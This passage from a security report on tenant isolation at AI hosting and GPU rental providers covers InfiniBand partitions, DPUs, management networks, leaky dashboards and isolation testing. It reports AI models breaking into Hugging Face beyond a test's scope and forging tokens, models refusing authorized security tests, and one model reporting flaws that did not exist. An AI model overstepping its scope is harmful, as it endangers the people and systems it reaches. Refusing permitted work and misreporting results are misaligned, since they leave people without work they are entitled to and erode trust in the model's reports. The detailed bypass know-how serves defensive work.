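InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends a similar pattern for AI agents, in which each agent runs in its own Kubernetes Job with short-lived credentials. A Job runs a pod until its task is finished, but that pod may still share a kernel with other tenants' pods, so small virtual machines fit better here. Their limited GPU support matters little because building images or converting datasets rarely needs a GPU.

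The main drawback of starting a new virtual machine for each job is the start-up time. If a platform runs 200,000 jobs a day and each machine takes three seconds to start, that adds 600,000 seconds of machine time a day, equivalent to about seven virtual machines running around the clock. A pool of machines that have already started can spare customers the wait, provided that each machine still handles only one job. For very short jobs, a provider might reuse a worker, but only for the same tenant.

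#### No standing secrets

A worker needs to read one input and write one output, and it can do both without a password that outlives the job. On Larch, a dataset preview could work like this:

1. A provider service takes the job from the queue and starts a new virtual machine.
2. It gives the machine one link for reading the dataset and another for writing the preview. Both expire after 15 minutes.
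3. The machine generates the preview. It can reach the two links and nothing else on the network.
4. The service deletes the machine, checks the preview's size and format, and publishes it.

An attacker who uploads a dataset that exploits a flaw in the converter gains access to just that dataset and control over its preview. Only the provider service holds the queue and database passwords, and it never opens the dataset. It does read the preview, so the preview should have a simple format and a strict size limit.

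Image builds are harder to isolate from the network because they install packages from the internet. Larch could give them the Listed or Open grade of outbound access, with internal addresses still blocked. If a build needs a password, for instance to fetch a private package, the customer should supply one that gives access only to their own resources.

Keys that create other credentials need extra protection. The secrets that the models read at Hugging Face included a key for signing identity tokens, which they used to make valid tokens of their own. According to trackr.live, keeping such a key in hardware that never releases it prevents theft but not misuse, because an intruder can still use the hardware to sign tokens. A separate signing service should therefore check whom each token is for, what it permits and how long it lasts.

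#### Write access to one job's output only

A build's registry credential should expire when the build ends and allow writes only to one customer's repository. The build needs to read only public base images and that customer's own images. The registry has to enforce these limits, since an attacker may control everything on the build machine.

Builders often cache the results of earlier steps to avoid repeating them. If tenants share that cache and can write to it, one tenant may be able to plant a file that ends up in another's image. The safe arrangement is a separate cache for each tenant, plus a shared one that only the provider can write to.

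The provider should also record a hash of each finished image and deploy the image by that hash instead of by name, so that overwriting the name in the registry later doesn't change what runs. It has to keep the hashes where build machines can't write to them. Before using a storage bucket, a worker should check that the expected account owns it, as Google's library now does.

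## Separating tenants on GPU networks, management networks and dashboards

Network policies and cloud firewalls cover a cluster's ordinary network, which connects its machines to the internet and to the provider's services. GPU servers usually have several other connections. A fast network lets GPUs in different servers work together on one model. A management network lets the provider control the hardware even when a server's operating system isn't running. Storage often has its own network, and a monitoring system collects measurements from all of these. Kubernetes network policies generally don't apply to these connections, so one tenant may be able to reach another through them even if every policy is correct.

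The risk is greatest at providers that rent out whole machines, because their customers usually have root access. Model-hosting companies often rent GPUs from these providers and so depend on how well the provider has separated these networks.

### How InfiniBand separates machines

Many clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a fast network that lets an adapter write directly into another machine's memory with little work for either processor. Oracle, which rents out both InfiniBand and Ethernet GPU clusters, says InfiniBand is harder to share. On its Ethernet clusters, a switch port stays closed until the server behind it has authenticated. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager has to communicate with every adapter over the same network it manages. InfiniBand's designers assumed that a single trusted organisation ran all the machines, but a cloud tenant with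 root may be hostile.

The subnet manager assigns each port to one or more partitions, which work like virtual networks on Ethernet. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. As NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains, a packet gets through only if the lower 15 bits match and at least one of the two ports is a full member. Two limited members of the same partition therefore can't communicate. The adapter and the switch next to it both enforce this rule, and a server can't choose its own partitions.

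Every InfiniBand network also has a default partition, numbered 0x7FFF, which the subnet manager uses to reach the machines. Servers should be limited members of this partition so they can communicate with the manager but not with each other. However, according to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, the company's management software makes every server a full member unless the operator changes the setting. A provider can therefore give every tenant a private partition and still leave them all connected through the default one.

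Partitions also don't restrict the subnet manager's own packets, which configure ports and discover what is on the network. A separate set of keys protects these and other management functions:

| Key | What it protects |
| --- | --- |
| M_Key | A port's settings, including its partitions |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the subnet manager's directory of the network |
| SM_Key | The handover from one subnet manager to another |
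| VS_Key | Functions that NVIDIA's diagnostic tools use |

At M_Key protection levels 0 and 1, anyone can read a port's settings without the key, and at level 0 they can also read the key. Levels 2 and 3 require the key to read settings as well as to change them.

These keys work like passwords and don't encrypt anything. NVIDIA has described tenants on a shared InfiniBand network as "cryptographically and logically separated", but its security overview says the keys play no part in cryptographic operations. A customer who needs encrypted traffic between servers would need to ask about that separately.

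If partitions fail, a tenant who can see a neighbour's machine on the network still can't automatically read or write its memory. That requires a key that the two machines have exchanged, and the adapter checks the key in hardware.

### Two misconfigured networks

Nanos and colleagues describe two InfiniBand failures from their tests of GPU rental companies. They found both with standard diagnostic software, which one provider had already installed.

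On one cluster, the provider had created a private partition for the testers, but the default key 0xFFFF was still active. Its top bit is 1, which means full membership of the default partition. A query to the subnet manager returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the hostnames revealed other customers and internal partitions. There may have been far fewer than 532 servers, because a GPU server often has eight InfiniBand ports.

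The testers showed that a tenant could list its neighbours, but not that it could exchange data with them. The partition rules would have allowed it to do so with any neighbour in the default partition. The testers told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key. The subnet manager always creates the default partition, so the practical fix is to make every server a limited member of it, as NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends and Oracle does.

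On the other cluster, the four test nodes could list 80 machines but couldn't contact each other. Different keys control discovery and contact. Discovery uses the subnet manager's type of packet, which partitions don't block, and the provider had set no M_Key to restrict it. The contact test needs matching partition keys, so a partition mistake can stop a tenant from using its own cluster while still letting it see its neighbours.

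The published description doesn't fully explain why contact failed. Nanos and colleagues say the four nodes were full members of both a private partition and the default one, which should have let them communicate. But the keys they list, 0x7001 and 0x7FFF, have a top bit of 0. If the ports held those exact values, the nodes were only limited members of both partitions, which would explain the failure. This is a guess, because configuration files record membership separately from the partition number.

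The provider said it had rushed to deliver the machines before it finished preparing the cluster, and had left out the M_Key. Paying customers may therefore have received better-prepared clusters, but evidently nothing in the provider's process stopped staff from handing over an unfinished one.

NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse its isolation features because InfiniBand is less widely understood than Ethernet. Its management software now offers three preset security profiles and a report that scores the network's settings. General is for a single tenant, Bare Metal Cloud sets up partitions, and Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds the full set of management keys and limits on management traffic. Bare Metal Cloud may not be enough for a provider whose tenants have root, since a missing management key was one of the faults on the second cluster.

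#### A request to remove a finding

Nanos and colleagues had published similar findings before. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, April 2026) named two providers, FPT Smart Cloud and Ori, that had misconfigured their partition keys and SA_Key. *FPT CLOUD* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel) repeats that a test in November 2025 showed "every other endpoint on the network".

After the April article appeared, one provider's marketing team twice asked Nanos and colleagues to remove or reword the sentence about visible endpoints. The team said the sentence could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues kept the finding but corrected the month of the test from December to November. They don't name the provider, and theirs is the only public account of the exchange.

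Keeping the finding was reasonable, because it mattered to customers who used the cluster in 2025. But a buyer reading the rating in 2026 also needs to know whether the provider has fixed the problem, and the April entries for FPT and Ori don't mention a repair. The fairest entry would include the test date, the provider's statement and whether anyone had checked the repair.

### Defending the fabric against a tenant with root

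The subnet manager decides which partitions a port belongs to by its adapter's GUID, a hardware identifier. Oracle found that a host with root access to the adapter can change its GUID, and NVIDIA's security overview also warns that an untrusted adapter may report a false one. NVIDIA has also said that GUIDs are hard-coded, "making spoofing nearly impossible", but Oracle's account is the better guide for a cloud provider because it covers customers who have root on rented machines.

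A tenant who copies another tenant's GUID might get into that tenant's partition. More likely, the subnet manager will detect the duplicate and disable both adapters, which cuts off the innocent tenant too. Oracle prevents this by giving the subnet manager a complete map of the network that lists the GUID expected at each switch port. Staff record the GUIDs when they assemble the racks at the factory. If a GUID appears at the wrong port, the subnet manager disables only that port.

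Oracle also gives each device its own management key and changes the keys daily. A firewall in the adapter's firmware stops customers' machines from sending the type of packet the subnet manager uses, and customers can't turn it off or install unsigned firmware. Oracle is describing its own service and doesn't cite an outside test, but auditors can ask other providers about the specific settings it names.

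### Network cards that are computers

NVIDIA's BlueField cards are data processing units (DPUs) that can apply firewall rules outside the host. A DPU has its own memory, operating system and management port. It is especially useful on rented physical machines that have no hypervisor. In *CoreWeave*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that CoreWeave has a DPU in every node and uses it as the boundary between tenants.

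This works only if the tenant can't control the card. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, its BlueField cards have three modes:

| Mode | What enforces rules on the card | What the host's administrator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIC | Nothing, since the card works as an ordinary adapter | Manage the card |
| DPU, the default on DPU models | The card's own operating system | Manage the card, update its firmware and change its mode |
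| Zero trust | The card's own operating system | Use the network, with management functions blocked |

In the default mode, a customer who administers a rented machine can reach the card's processor through the private link, which NVIDIA calls RShim. The customer can also switch the card to NIC mode, which takes effect after a reset and bypasses the rules on that processor.

Zero-trust mode can close this link, block firmware changes from the host and stop the host from taking control of a port. It can also hide hardware counters and block tracing. The operator can set each restriction separately, so an auditor should check all five rather than assume the mode enables them all. The host can't turn the mode on or off; the operator does that from the card's operating system or its management controller.

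Most of the restrictions apply immediately, but closing the link requires a power cycle, according to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*. The operator should therefore check that the link is closed after power-cycling the machine.

#### Why reinstalling the host is not enough

A tenant's changes to a DPU survive a reinstall of the server because the installer writes only to the host's disks, and the DPU's operating system and firmware are stored on the card. In the default mode, NVIDIA's documented procedure allows the host to install a complete new system on the card, and that system would then handle the next tenant's traffic.

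Nanos and colleagues don't report finding a tampered card, but they did find a host with the private link open, and the vendor documents the procedure, so the risk is realistic. They recommend reinstalling the card's operating system and firmware between tenants. The provider should do this through the card's own management connection, since the previous tenant may have altered the host.

### Hardware-management and storage networks

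Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the host's operating system. It can switch the server on and off, show its screen and start it from a different system image. Nanos and colleagues found management networks that tenants could reach, and saw information about other tenants there. They don't say how many providers had this problem or report taking control of a server this way, but an attacker with a BMC's password could do so.

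NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI clouds, calls for these controllers to be on a dedicated, restricted network that can't be reached directly from the public internet or the provider's office network.

A DPU has its own BMC, and NVIDIA's zero-trust setup manages the card through it. A provider therefore needs to keep the tenant off the management network as well as close the private link from the host.

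CoreWeave disables both connections between the host's operating system and the BMC, according to Nanos and colleagues. The BMCs can communicate with the control plane but not with each other, which makes it harder for an attacker to spread from one to the next. Very large customers can reach their own machines' BMCs through a gateway. By default, customers also lack some performance-analysis tools and the standard Linux service manager. Nanos and colleagues say many experienced users find the restrictions too limiting.

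In the 2026 tests, some storage servers didn't correctly check which tenant could open which volume. Another problem was a mistake in the storage setup that let customers out of their virtual network and onto the physical network beneath it. Nanos and colleagues give few details of either problem. Like other internal services, the storage server should check every tenant's credential even if its network is separate.

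GPUs within a server, and sometimes across a few servers, also have direct links such as NVLink. If a provider divides a group of linked GPUs among tenants, it has to separate the tenants on those links too.

### The dashboard with one key

One provider in the 2026 tests gave customers a Grafana dashboard that charted measurements stored in Prometheus. The testers had rented four nodes but could also see somebody else's machine, because the provider had misconfigured the dashboard's access token. They reported the problem to the provider.

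The testers then found a larger fault. Tenants now saw separate charts, but they were separated only in the display, because the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and metrics. When the testers sent requests directly to Prometheus, they received data about every other tenant, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues say the provider patched the exposure of the agency's data within a week, and that they verified the repair.

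The table lists the data they found. The uses are inferences.

| Data | What an outsider could learn |
| --- | --- |
| GPU and NVLink activity | When a customer is training a model and how much hardware stands idle |
| Project names, pod names and pod counts | What the customer is working on and roughly how large it is |
| Storage use by directory | Names of projects or datasets, and how fast they grow |
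| Request counts and response times for hosted models | How busy the customer's service is |
| Firewall and switch measurements | How the provider's network is arranged |
| Tenants of companies that resell the GPUs | Who the resellers' customers are |
| Administration pages exposed on other tenants' machines | Where to try an attack |

The administration pages may have had a known flaw, but the testers didn't try it because they had no suitable machine of their own to test it on. They don't report seeing prompts or model weights. Still, the key gave access to logs as well as measurements, and programs sometimes write passwords or users' input to their logs.

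As with Larch's log store, the fix is to give each tenant a separate token. If the store can't check tokens itself, a gateway that customers can't bypass can check them instead. If somebody then links a dashboard to the wrong tenant's data, the store or the gateway rejects the request. The provider should also keep firewall and switch measurements in a separate system, since customers don't need them. Nanos and colleagues add that staff shouldn't be able to open a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission.

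### Checks before handover and reuse

A provider should check all of these systems before handing a cluster to a customer. Between customers, it should clean up as described in the last column and then repeat the checks.

| System | Before handover | Before the next tenant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfiniBand partitions | Each port is a full member of its tenant's partition and a limited member of the default one. The tenant's nodes can communicate with each other. | Remove the ports from the old partition and confirm that they can't reach the old tenant's remaining nodes |
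| InfiniBand management | Each port has its own M_Key at level 2, and the SA_Key and SM_Key are random. Discovery from a tenant's node lists no other tenant's machines. | Change the keys and compare every GUID with the inventory |
| DPU | All five zero-trust restrictions are on after a power cycle | Reinstall the card's operating system and firmware |
| BMC | The tenant can't reach any controller from the host or the network, unless the provider has granted access to the tenant's own | Reset accounts and settings, and verify the firmware |
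| Storage | The tenant can open only its own volumes and can't reach the physical storage network | Revoke credentials and erase local disks |
| Monitoring | The tenant's token returns only its own data when used directly on the store | Revoke the token and hide the old tenant's history |
| Host | The machine runs approved software, and the provider's login key doesn't open every other machine | Start from a clean image over the network and reinstall |

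The provider should remove a machine from the old tenant's networks before reinstalling it, so that the old tenant can't interfere with the reinstall. Oracle automatically removes a machine's GUIDs from the customer's partition when the rental ends, and its control plane regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's. CoreWeave checks firmware cryptographically before a machine accepts work, which can reveal changes that a disk reinstall would leave in place.

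Several of the checks have to run from the tenant's side, with a customer's access. A report from NVIDIA's management software can show that the keys are set, but not that a dashboard's token gives too much read access. The software that assigns machines to customers should not release a machine until every check has passed, because staff rushing to deliver a cluster may skip a checklist.

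## Testing that isolation holds

A provider's settings show only how it meant the platform to work, so somebody has to test the isolation by acting as a customer, trying to reach things that customers shouldn't reach, and recording the results. The order of the steps matters because the tester is attacking a live system that holds other people's data.

### Permission, accounts and dummy data

The tester first needs written permission from everyone whose systems the test may touch. FedRAMP (2022), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, makes the provider responsible for getting permission from third parties. A model-hosting company that rents its machines therefore also has to ask the company it rents them from. The agreement should list the accounts, addresses and dates, name a contact on each side, and state who must be told immediately about a serious finding.

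Some companies give researchers standing permission to test isolation. Microsoft's rules of engagement encourage them to create trial tenants for cross-tenant tests and to try breaking out of certain shared containers, if they stop as soon as they succeed. The rules forbid accessing other customers' data, overloading services and using anyone else's credentials, including leaked ones.

The tester also needs two accounts of their own on the production platform. FedRAMP asks providers for two full production tenants and won't normally accept a development environment, because development environments rarely match production. FedRAMP expects a production system to withstand the test, though some providers will worry about disruption.

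The tester attacks from the first account. The second holds dummy data, such as a model, a dataset, a secret and some log lines, each containing a unique random marker. If a marker turns up in the first account, the tester has proved cross-tenant access without seeing a real customer's data. The tester can also limit searches to the markers. With a marked second account, SemiAnalysis's testers could have shown that the dashboard's key was too powerful without receiving every other tenant's data.

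### A matrix of 60 connections

Before connecting to anything, the tester writes down the expected results, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. Larch, the invented platform, runs customer code in four places: inference pods, training jobs, image builds and notebooks. Pairing each place with each of 15 destinations gives 60 pairs.

Only five connections should succeed. Inference pods look up the model store's name and fetch weights from the store. Training jobs and notebooks reach the store at a fixed address. Builds reach only the image registry, which also holds packages that Larch has fetched in advance.

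| Destination | Should connect from | Positive control can run from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant resolver | Inference | An inference pod |
| Model store | Inference, training, notebook | A training job |
| Image registry | Build | A build |
| Second account's pod on the same node | Nowhere | Request gateway |
| Second account's pod on another node | Nowhere | Request gateway |
| Request gateway | Nowhere | Larch's public load balancer |
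| Request queue | Nowhere | Request gateway |
| Log store | Nowhere | Log collector |
| Kubernetes API server, service address | Nowhere | Larch's deployment tool |
| Kubernetes API server, real address | Nowhere | The node |
| Metadata service | Nowhere | The node |
| Kubelet on another node | Nowhere | API server |
| Hardware-management controller | Nowhere | Larch's management network |
| Tester's own server on the internet | Nowhere | Tester's computer |
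| Public name resolver | Nowhere | Tester's computer |

The matrix leaves out the kubelet on the pod's own node because network policies can't block access to it. The tester checks separately that this kubelet requires a login. Each destination also needs tests on more than one port, and over IPv6 if the platform uses it.

The workers that convert datasets and generate previews should be a fifth place to test from, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started on one. Customers can't normally run code on these workers, so the provider has to run the test program itself.

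Larch has rules at both ends of many connections, so a blocked attempt doesn't show which end blocked it. If the tenant's outbound rules have failed, the queue's inbound rules may hide the failure. Larch can test the outbound rules alone by setting up a dummy service that accepts connections from anyone and checking whether customer code can reach it.

### Positive controls

Suppose the test plan lists an old port number for the log store. All four attempts to reach it fail, and the tester records four successful blocks, although the store may be reachable on its current port. The five permitted connections don't reveal this mistake, because they show that the test pods have a working network but not that the log store was listening on the port tested.

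Each of the 55 expected failures therefore needs a positive control, a connection to the same address and port that should succeed. The control should run at about the same time as the blocked attempt, in case the service was restarting. The best control starts from the same node, in a pod that the provider has temporarily allowed through at both ends, so that the rule is the main remaining difference between the two connections. Controls from the sources in the table are easier to arrange but show only that the destination was working.

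Kubernetes' own test suite once had a weakness in that only 4 of its 25 network-policy tests confirmed that some connections worked before applying a policy, although all of them checked permitted connections afterwards (*KEP-1611*, 2020).

Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes a replacement for the project's earlier network policy tests. The new test starts nine pods in three namespaces and tries all 81 connections, including each pod's connection to itself. It then applies a policy, tries all 81 again and compares the results with a table of expected ones. The test exposed a bug in one network plugin that cut off a whole namespace, even after the testers had deleted every policy. A test that looked only for blocked connections from that namespace would have passed.

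Customers can't run most of these controls because only the provider has legitimate access to the queue or the log store. They can therefore prove a leak with their own tests, but they can't properly confirm that access is blocked.

### Reading a failed connection

Connections fail in different ways, and some of those failures mean that the boundary is open.

| Result | Possible causes | Verdict where the tester expected a block |
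| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | A rule dropped the packets, the service was down, or only the reply got lost | Pass if the control connected and nothing arrived at the destination |
| Refusal | The destination answered that no program was using that port, or a firewall sent the refusal | Fail, unless the provider can show that the firewall sent it |
| Authentication error | The connection reached a service, which then demanded a login | Fail, since only the login stopped the attempt |
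| Name not found | The resolver didn't answer for that name | No verdict. Repeat with the numerical address |
| Error page from a proxy | The proxy answered in place of the destination | No verdict until the proxy's log shows whether it contacted the destination |

Authentication errors are the easiest results for testers to misread, because "access denied" looks like a sign that isolation is working. Replicate's queue required a password, but Wiz got in through a session that was already authenticated.

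UDP, which name lookups use, has no handshake, so the tester can conclude even less from a missing reply than from a TCP timeout. The tester has to watch for packets at the receiving end, which is one reason to use the tester's own server as the internet destination.

### Stopping, cleaning up and retesting

The tester stops at the first proof that isolation has failed, such as a reply from the queue or a marker from the second account. Microsoft forbids anything beyond an initial proof of concept, including listing internal files, collecting secrets and moving to other machines. Nanos and colleagues stopped one InfiniBand test after the list of hostnames revealed other customers.

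Testers who stop early don't learn how much an attacker could reach through the flaw. Wiz learned how serious SAP's flaw was only by exploring what lay behind the filter. The provider's engineers can work out the rest on paper with the single-mistake test, or give hired testers written permission to go one step further. FedRAMP requires testers to report how several flaws could combine into one attack.

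Under Microsoft's rules, testers who accidentally see someone else's data must stop, notify the company, delete the data and mention the incident in the report. Reports shouldn't contain working passwords, even encrypted ones.

Cleanup covers the test pods, the dummy data, the credentials and the exemptions for the positive controls. The exemptions matter most because any that remain leave a new gap in the boundary.

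After the repair, the tester repeats the failed attempt and then tries variations, such as another port, protocol, user ID or placement. Wiz bypassed SAP's first repair on a second attempt. The provider should add the failed case and its variations to its regular tests.

### What 300 clean trials show

Some faults only occasionally let through traffic that should be blocked, such as during the short gap before the network plugin has processed a new pod's rules. Passing the test once is poor evidence against such a fault, so the tester repeats it with new pods.

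Let *p* be the chance that one trial finds a leak. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. If the block failed more often than that, 300 trials would have had at least a 95% chance of catching it.

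If Larch starts 20,000 pods a day, a 1% leak rate would mean 200 of them are unprotected. Lowering the bound on the leak rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the tester runs 30 trials on each of ten nodes in a large cluster, and the fault is a crashed network plugin. The crash affects every pod on its node, so the 300 trials cover only ten independent cases, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If every node gets its rules from one template, the 300 trials amount to a single test of that template.

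The bound is even weaker against an attacker, because it applies only to the kind of trial the tester chose. At SAP, 300 attempts under ordinary user IDs might all have failed, while an attacker with the proxy's ID would have got through every time. Attackers can also keep trying, and with a leak rate of 1%, someone who restarts a pod 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. After a few hundred clean repeats, a tester usually learns more from a new kind of attempt than from repeating the same one.

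### Comparing the methods

Connection tests are one of several ways to check a platform. The others find different faults.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version check | Software has a known flaw according to its version number | Unsafe settings, unknown flaws, and whether an attacker can use the flaw here |
| Configuration review | Missing or contradictory rules | Rules that nothing enforces, and ports that the configuration doesn't list |
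| Live connection tests | What happened on one path at one time | Every path that nobody tried |
| Automated reasoning over network rules | No packet can get through if the model of the network is right | Parts of the network outside the model, and bugs in enforcement |
| Expert penetration test | How several weaknesses combine | Anything outside the scope, and later changes |
| Bug bounty | Flaws that outsiders find at any time of year | Parts of the platform that no outsider examined |
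| Compliance certificate | An assessor checked certain controls on a certain date | Systems outside the assessment |

#### Version numbers and observed behaviour

SemiAnalysis's open audit tool includes a version check and a behaviour test. The version check compares installed software with a list of minimum versions that the firm updates daily from vendors' bulletins. At one low-rated provider, it found Docker Engine 29.1.3, which predates the fix in version 29.5.1 for a flaw in the command that copies files to and from containers. The provider should update, but the version number doesn't show whether anyone there uses the command on customers' containers.

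For the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, the tool can also start a test container and report whether the host actually behaves unsafely. A positive result is much stronger evidence of the flaw than an old version number. The test also avoids a false alarm when a vendor has added the fix to an older version without changing its main version number.

A negative result applies only to the flaw and machine tested. The test also needs a positive control, because a broken test program could give a negative result even if the flaw is present. The tester can first run the program on a private machine with the vulnerable version installed, where the result should be positive.

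#### Ports that the configuration doesn't list

In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) measured how much a review of configuration files can miss. They installed 287 open-source Kubernetes applications, one at a time, in an otherwise empty cluster and compared each configuration with the ports the application actually opened. They found 634 network misconfigurations in 259 of the applications.

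Of these, 188 involved open ports that the configuration didn't declare. Kubernetes doesn't enforce the list of declared ports, which serves only as documentation. Tools that read only configuration files can't find such ports. The five other tools in the comparison also examine running systems, but none of them found these ports.

One application, Concourse, builds and tests software on a group of worker machines. Its main server opened ports for controlling the workers. Only the server itself should have been able to reach these ports, but any pod in the cluster could, and the researchers used them to start containers and edit running jobs. The port numbers changed at every start, so the researchers ran each application twice and compared the results.

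They also turned on the network policies that came with 101 of the applications. In 18 of these applications, other pods could still reach misconfigured ports. Some of the policies applied to pods on the host network, where they have no effect.

Bufalino and colleagues ran the applications alone in a small test cluster, so their figures apply to published software, not to any provider's platform. But providers install software like this, so a reviewer who derives network rules from its declared ports may get them wrong.

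#### Testing the network plugin

The plugin that enforces the rules can also have bugs. Cyclonus, an open-source tool, generates over a hundred combinations of policies and checks whether the connections observed under each one match those expected. By 2021 it had found issues in almost every plugin its developers tried, according to Kubernetes. Two of the plugin projects, Antrea and Calico, had already merged fixes.

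Those results are old, but plugins keep changing, so a provider should run a suite like Cyclonus on a test cluster before upgrading its plugin. Because the suite uses invented policies, the provider also has to test its own. Cyclonus' project page lists daily runs for Antrea and Cilium. According to the page, active development has moved to the official Kubernetes project for network policies.

#### Proving that no path exists

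A live test tries a few packets out of an enormous number of possible ones. Automated reasoning covers all of them at once by treating the network's rules as a logic problem. Backes, Bayless and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, describe Tiros, a tool that Amazon built for this. It works roughly as follows:

1. Tiros takes a snapshot of a customer's network settings.
2. It combines the snapshot with a description, in logic, of how each kind of component treats a packet.
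3. It adds a question, such as whether any packet from the internet can reach a server's login port.
4. A solver searches for a packet and a path that satisfy all of these conditions together.

In one version, each component is a point in a graph and each possible hop is a link. Addresses and ports are unknowns, and conditions on them determine which links are open. For instance, the link from a server to its subnet is open only if the packet's source address matches the server's. Any solution the solver finds is a hole in the isolation, while a proof that none exists means that no packet can get through under those rules.

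The faster of two solvers typically took 1.4 seconds per snapshot, and never more than 2.6, on 10,000 customer snapshots from December 2018. It also handled 100,000 machines in most tests with artificial networks. But it took almost an hour on one network of 10,000 machines with very many separate paths, while the other solver took 81 seconds. Amazon uses Tiros to produce some of its evidence for payment-card audits, and the hedge fund Bridgewater uses it to check new network designs before deploying them.

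Anyone can verify a reported path by following it, but a "no path" answer depends on the solver having no bugs. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) presents a tool that reduces this dependence by producing proofs a separate program can check. It generated and verified proofs for a set of hard "no path" questions that Tiros had received in production over several weeks.

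Microsoft checks its networks at a similar scale. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) reports that Azure has used a tool called SecGuru to check access lists since 2013. A newer tool checks how the machines forward traffic. According to Microsoft's *Network verification*, this newer tool covers all the company's datacentres and makes more than five billion solver queries a day.

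Tiros covers more packets than testing could, and Backes and colleagues write that it gives assurance that testing could never provide. However, its proof applies only to its model of the network. Reachability Analyzer, a similar Amazon tool, sends no packets, ignores IPv6 and can't evaluate firewall rules based on domain names, according to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*. It also doesn't support Kubernetes network policies, so it can't analyze traffic between two pods on one node.

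A provider can use the model to look for paths, and run live tests to check that the network matches the model. If a test connects where the model predicts a block, either the model is wrong or some component isn't enforcing the rules, and the provider needs to find out which.

#### Penetration testers and bounty hunters

Skilled testers look for combinations of weaknesses that automated tools miss, such as a token in one place that gives access to a service in another. FedRAMP has them start with the highest permissions a customer can have and turn off devices that would block an attack from outside, so that they spend their time on the system behind those devices. It requires a new test at least every 12 months.

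A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws whenever they find them. Companies can encourage researchers to look for isolation flaws by paying more for them. For a 2025 event, Microsoft raised rewards by 50% for cross-tenant data leaks or privilege gains. Microsoft says its cloud bounty rules let participants test only tenants they own.

Nanos and colleagues know of only one GPU rental company, Together, that pays bug bounties. The others offer at best a contact address for reports. A bounty that draws no reports is weak evidence of security, because perhaps nobody looked, but a provider without a bounty has even less evidence.

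#### Certificates

A certificate's value depends on what its standard requires the assessor to check. The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is unusually specific about tenants. According to WithPCI, which reproduces its text, providers with several tenants must run a penetration test at least every six months to confirm that the tenants are separated from one another. This has been mandatory since March 31, 2025. The guidance suggests setting up temporary mock tenants and trying to get into one from another and from the internet.

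The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* limits the tenant rules to shared services where customers manage all or part of their own environment. Many model-hosting platforms fit that description, but the standard is about payment-card data, so a platform that handles none may never be tested against it. A buyer should find out which systems an assessment covered before relying on a certificate.

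### AI systems as testers

AI systems can already do some of this work, and SemiAnalysis's testers used several models for the demonstrations in their 2026 audit. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused many requests, even for authorized tests, so the team wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models. The most permissive of these, DeepSeek V4, sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist or wrote programs that didn't reproduce the behaviour being tested. The team had an OpenAI model check the results against a fixed list of criteria. An AI system's report of a leak therefore needs the same proof as a person's, such as the marker from the second account.

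Nanos and colleagues also looked for a wider effect in the number of published flaws and found mixed evidence:

- Five products they use in their tests, including Kubernetes, Docker and NVIDIA's GPU driver, showed no clear change.
- The Linux kernel was heading for its busiest month in August 2026, but June was close to the long-run median, and the overall effect wasn't statistically significant.
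- Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, published significantly more than a comparison group.
- Published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software rose sharply, which the authors think is more likely due to heavier use and faster change.

They are sceptical of their own positive result. Glasswing members have a publicity motive for reporting many fixes, and the team ran many other comparisons that showed nothing, so one might look significant by chance. But Google's Chrome team reported that AI agents had helped it fix far more bugs, including one that was 13 years old. Publication may also lag behind discovery because human reviewers can't keep up.

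These counts leave out the work most relevant to a hosting provider. They cover flaws in published software, but many of the failures in SemiAnalysis's audit were individual providers' misconfigurations, which never enter a public catalogue. An AI agent that looks for misconfigurations every night could be very useful even if the counts never change.

Such an agent needs to be confined too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. An instruction to stay in scope may not be enough, so a provider should enforce the agent's scope with outbound rules and give it credentials only for the two test accounts.

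### Testing after every change

A clean result applies only to the platform as it was on the day of the test. PCI DSS requires service providers that separate card data from other networks to test the separation every six months and after any change to it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. A hosting provider should run the matrix more often, on every deployment, because a change to a storage driver or a monitoring tool can also open a path into the internal network.

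The matrix is quick enough to automate. If each blocked attempt takes five seconds to time out, the 55 blocked attempts take less than five minutes one after another, or about 70 seconds if the four placements run in parallel. Larch could deploy each change to a small part of the platform, run the matrix there and continue only if all 60 results match.

The tests should also cover changes to policies and pods. The Kubernetes project listed three cases that its older suite didn't test: existing pods under new policies, new pods under existing policies, and pods whose labels keep changing. A test matrix that always starts new pods after the policies are in place would miss the first case.

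Between deployments, two permanent test tenants can repeat the matrix from a different node each time. They must get their rules from the same template as paying customers and have no special exemptions, or they will test an arrangement that no customer has. The provider should handle their results in three ways:

- If an expected block opens, an alarm goes to the engineer on call, and deployments stop.
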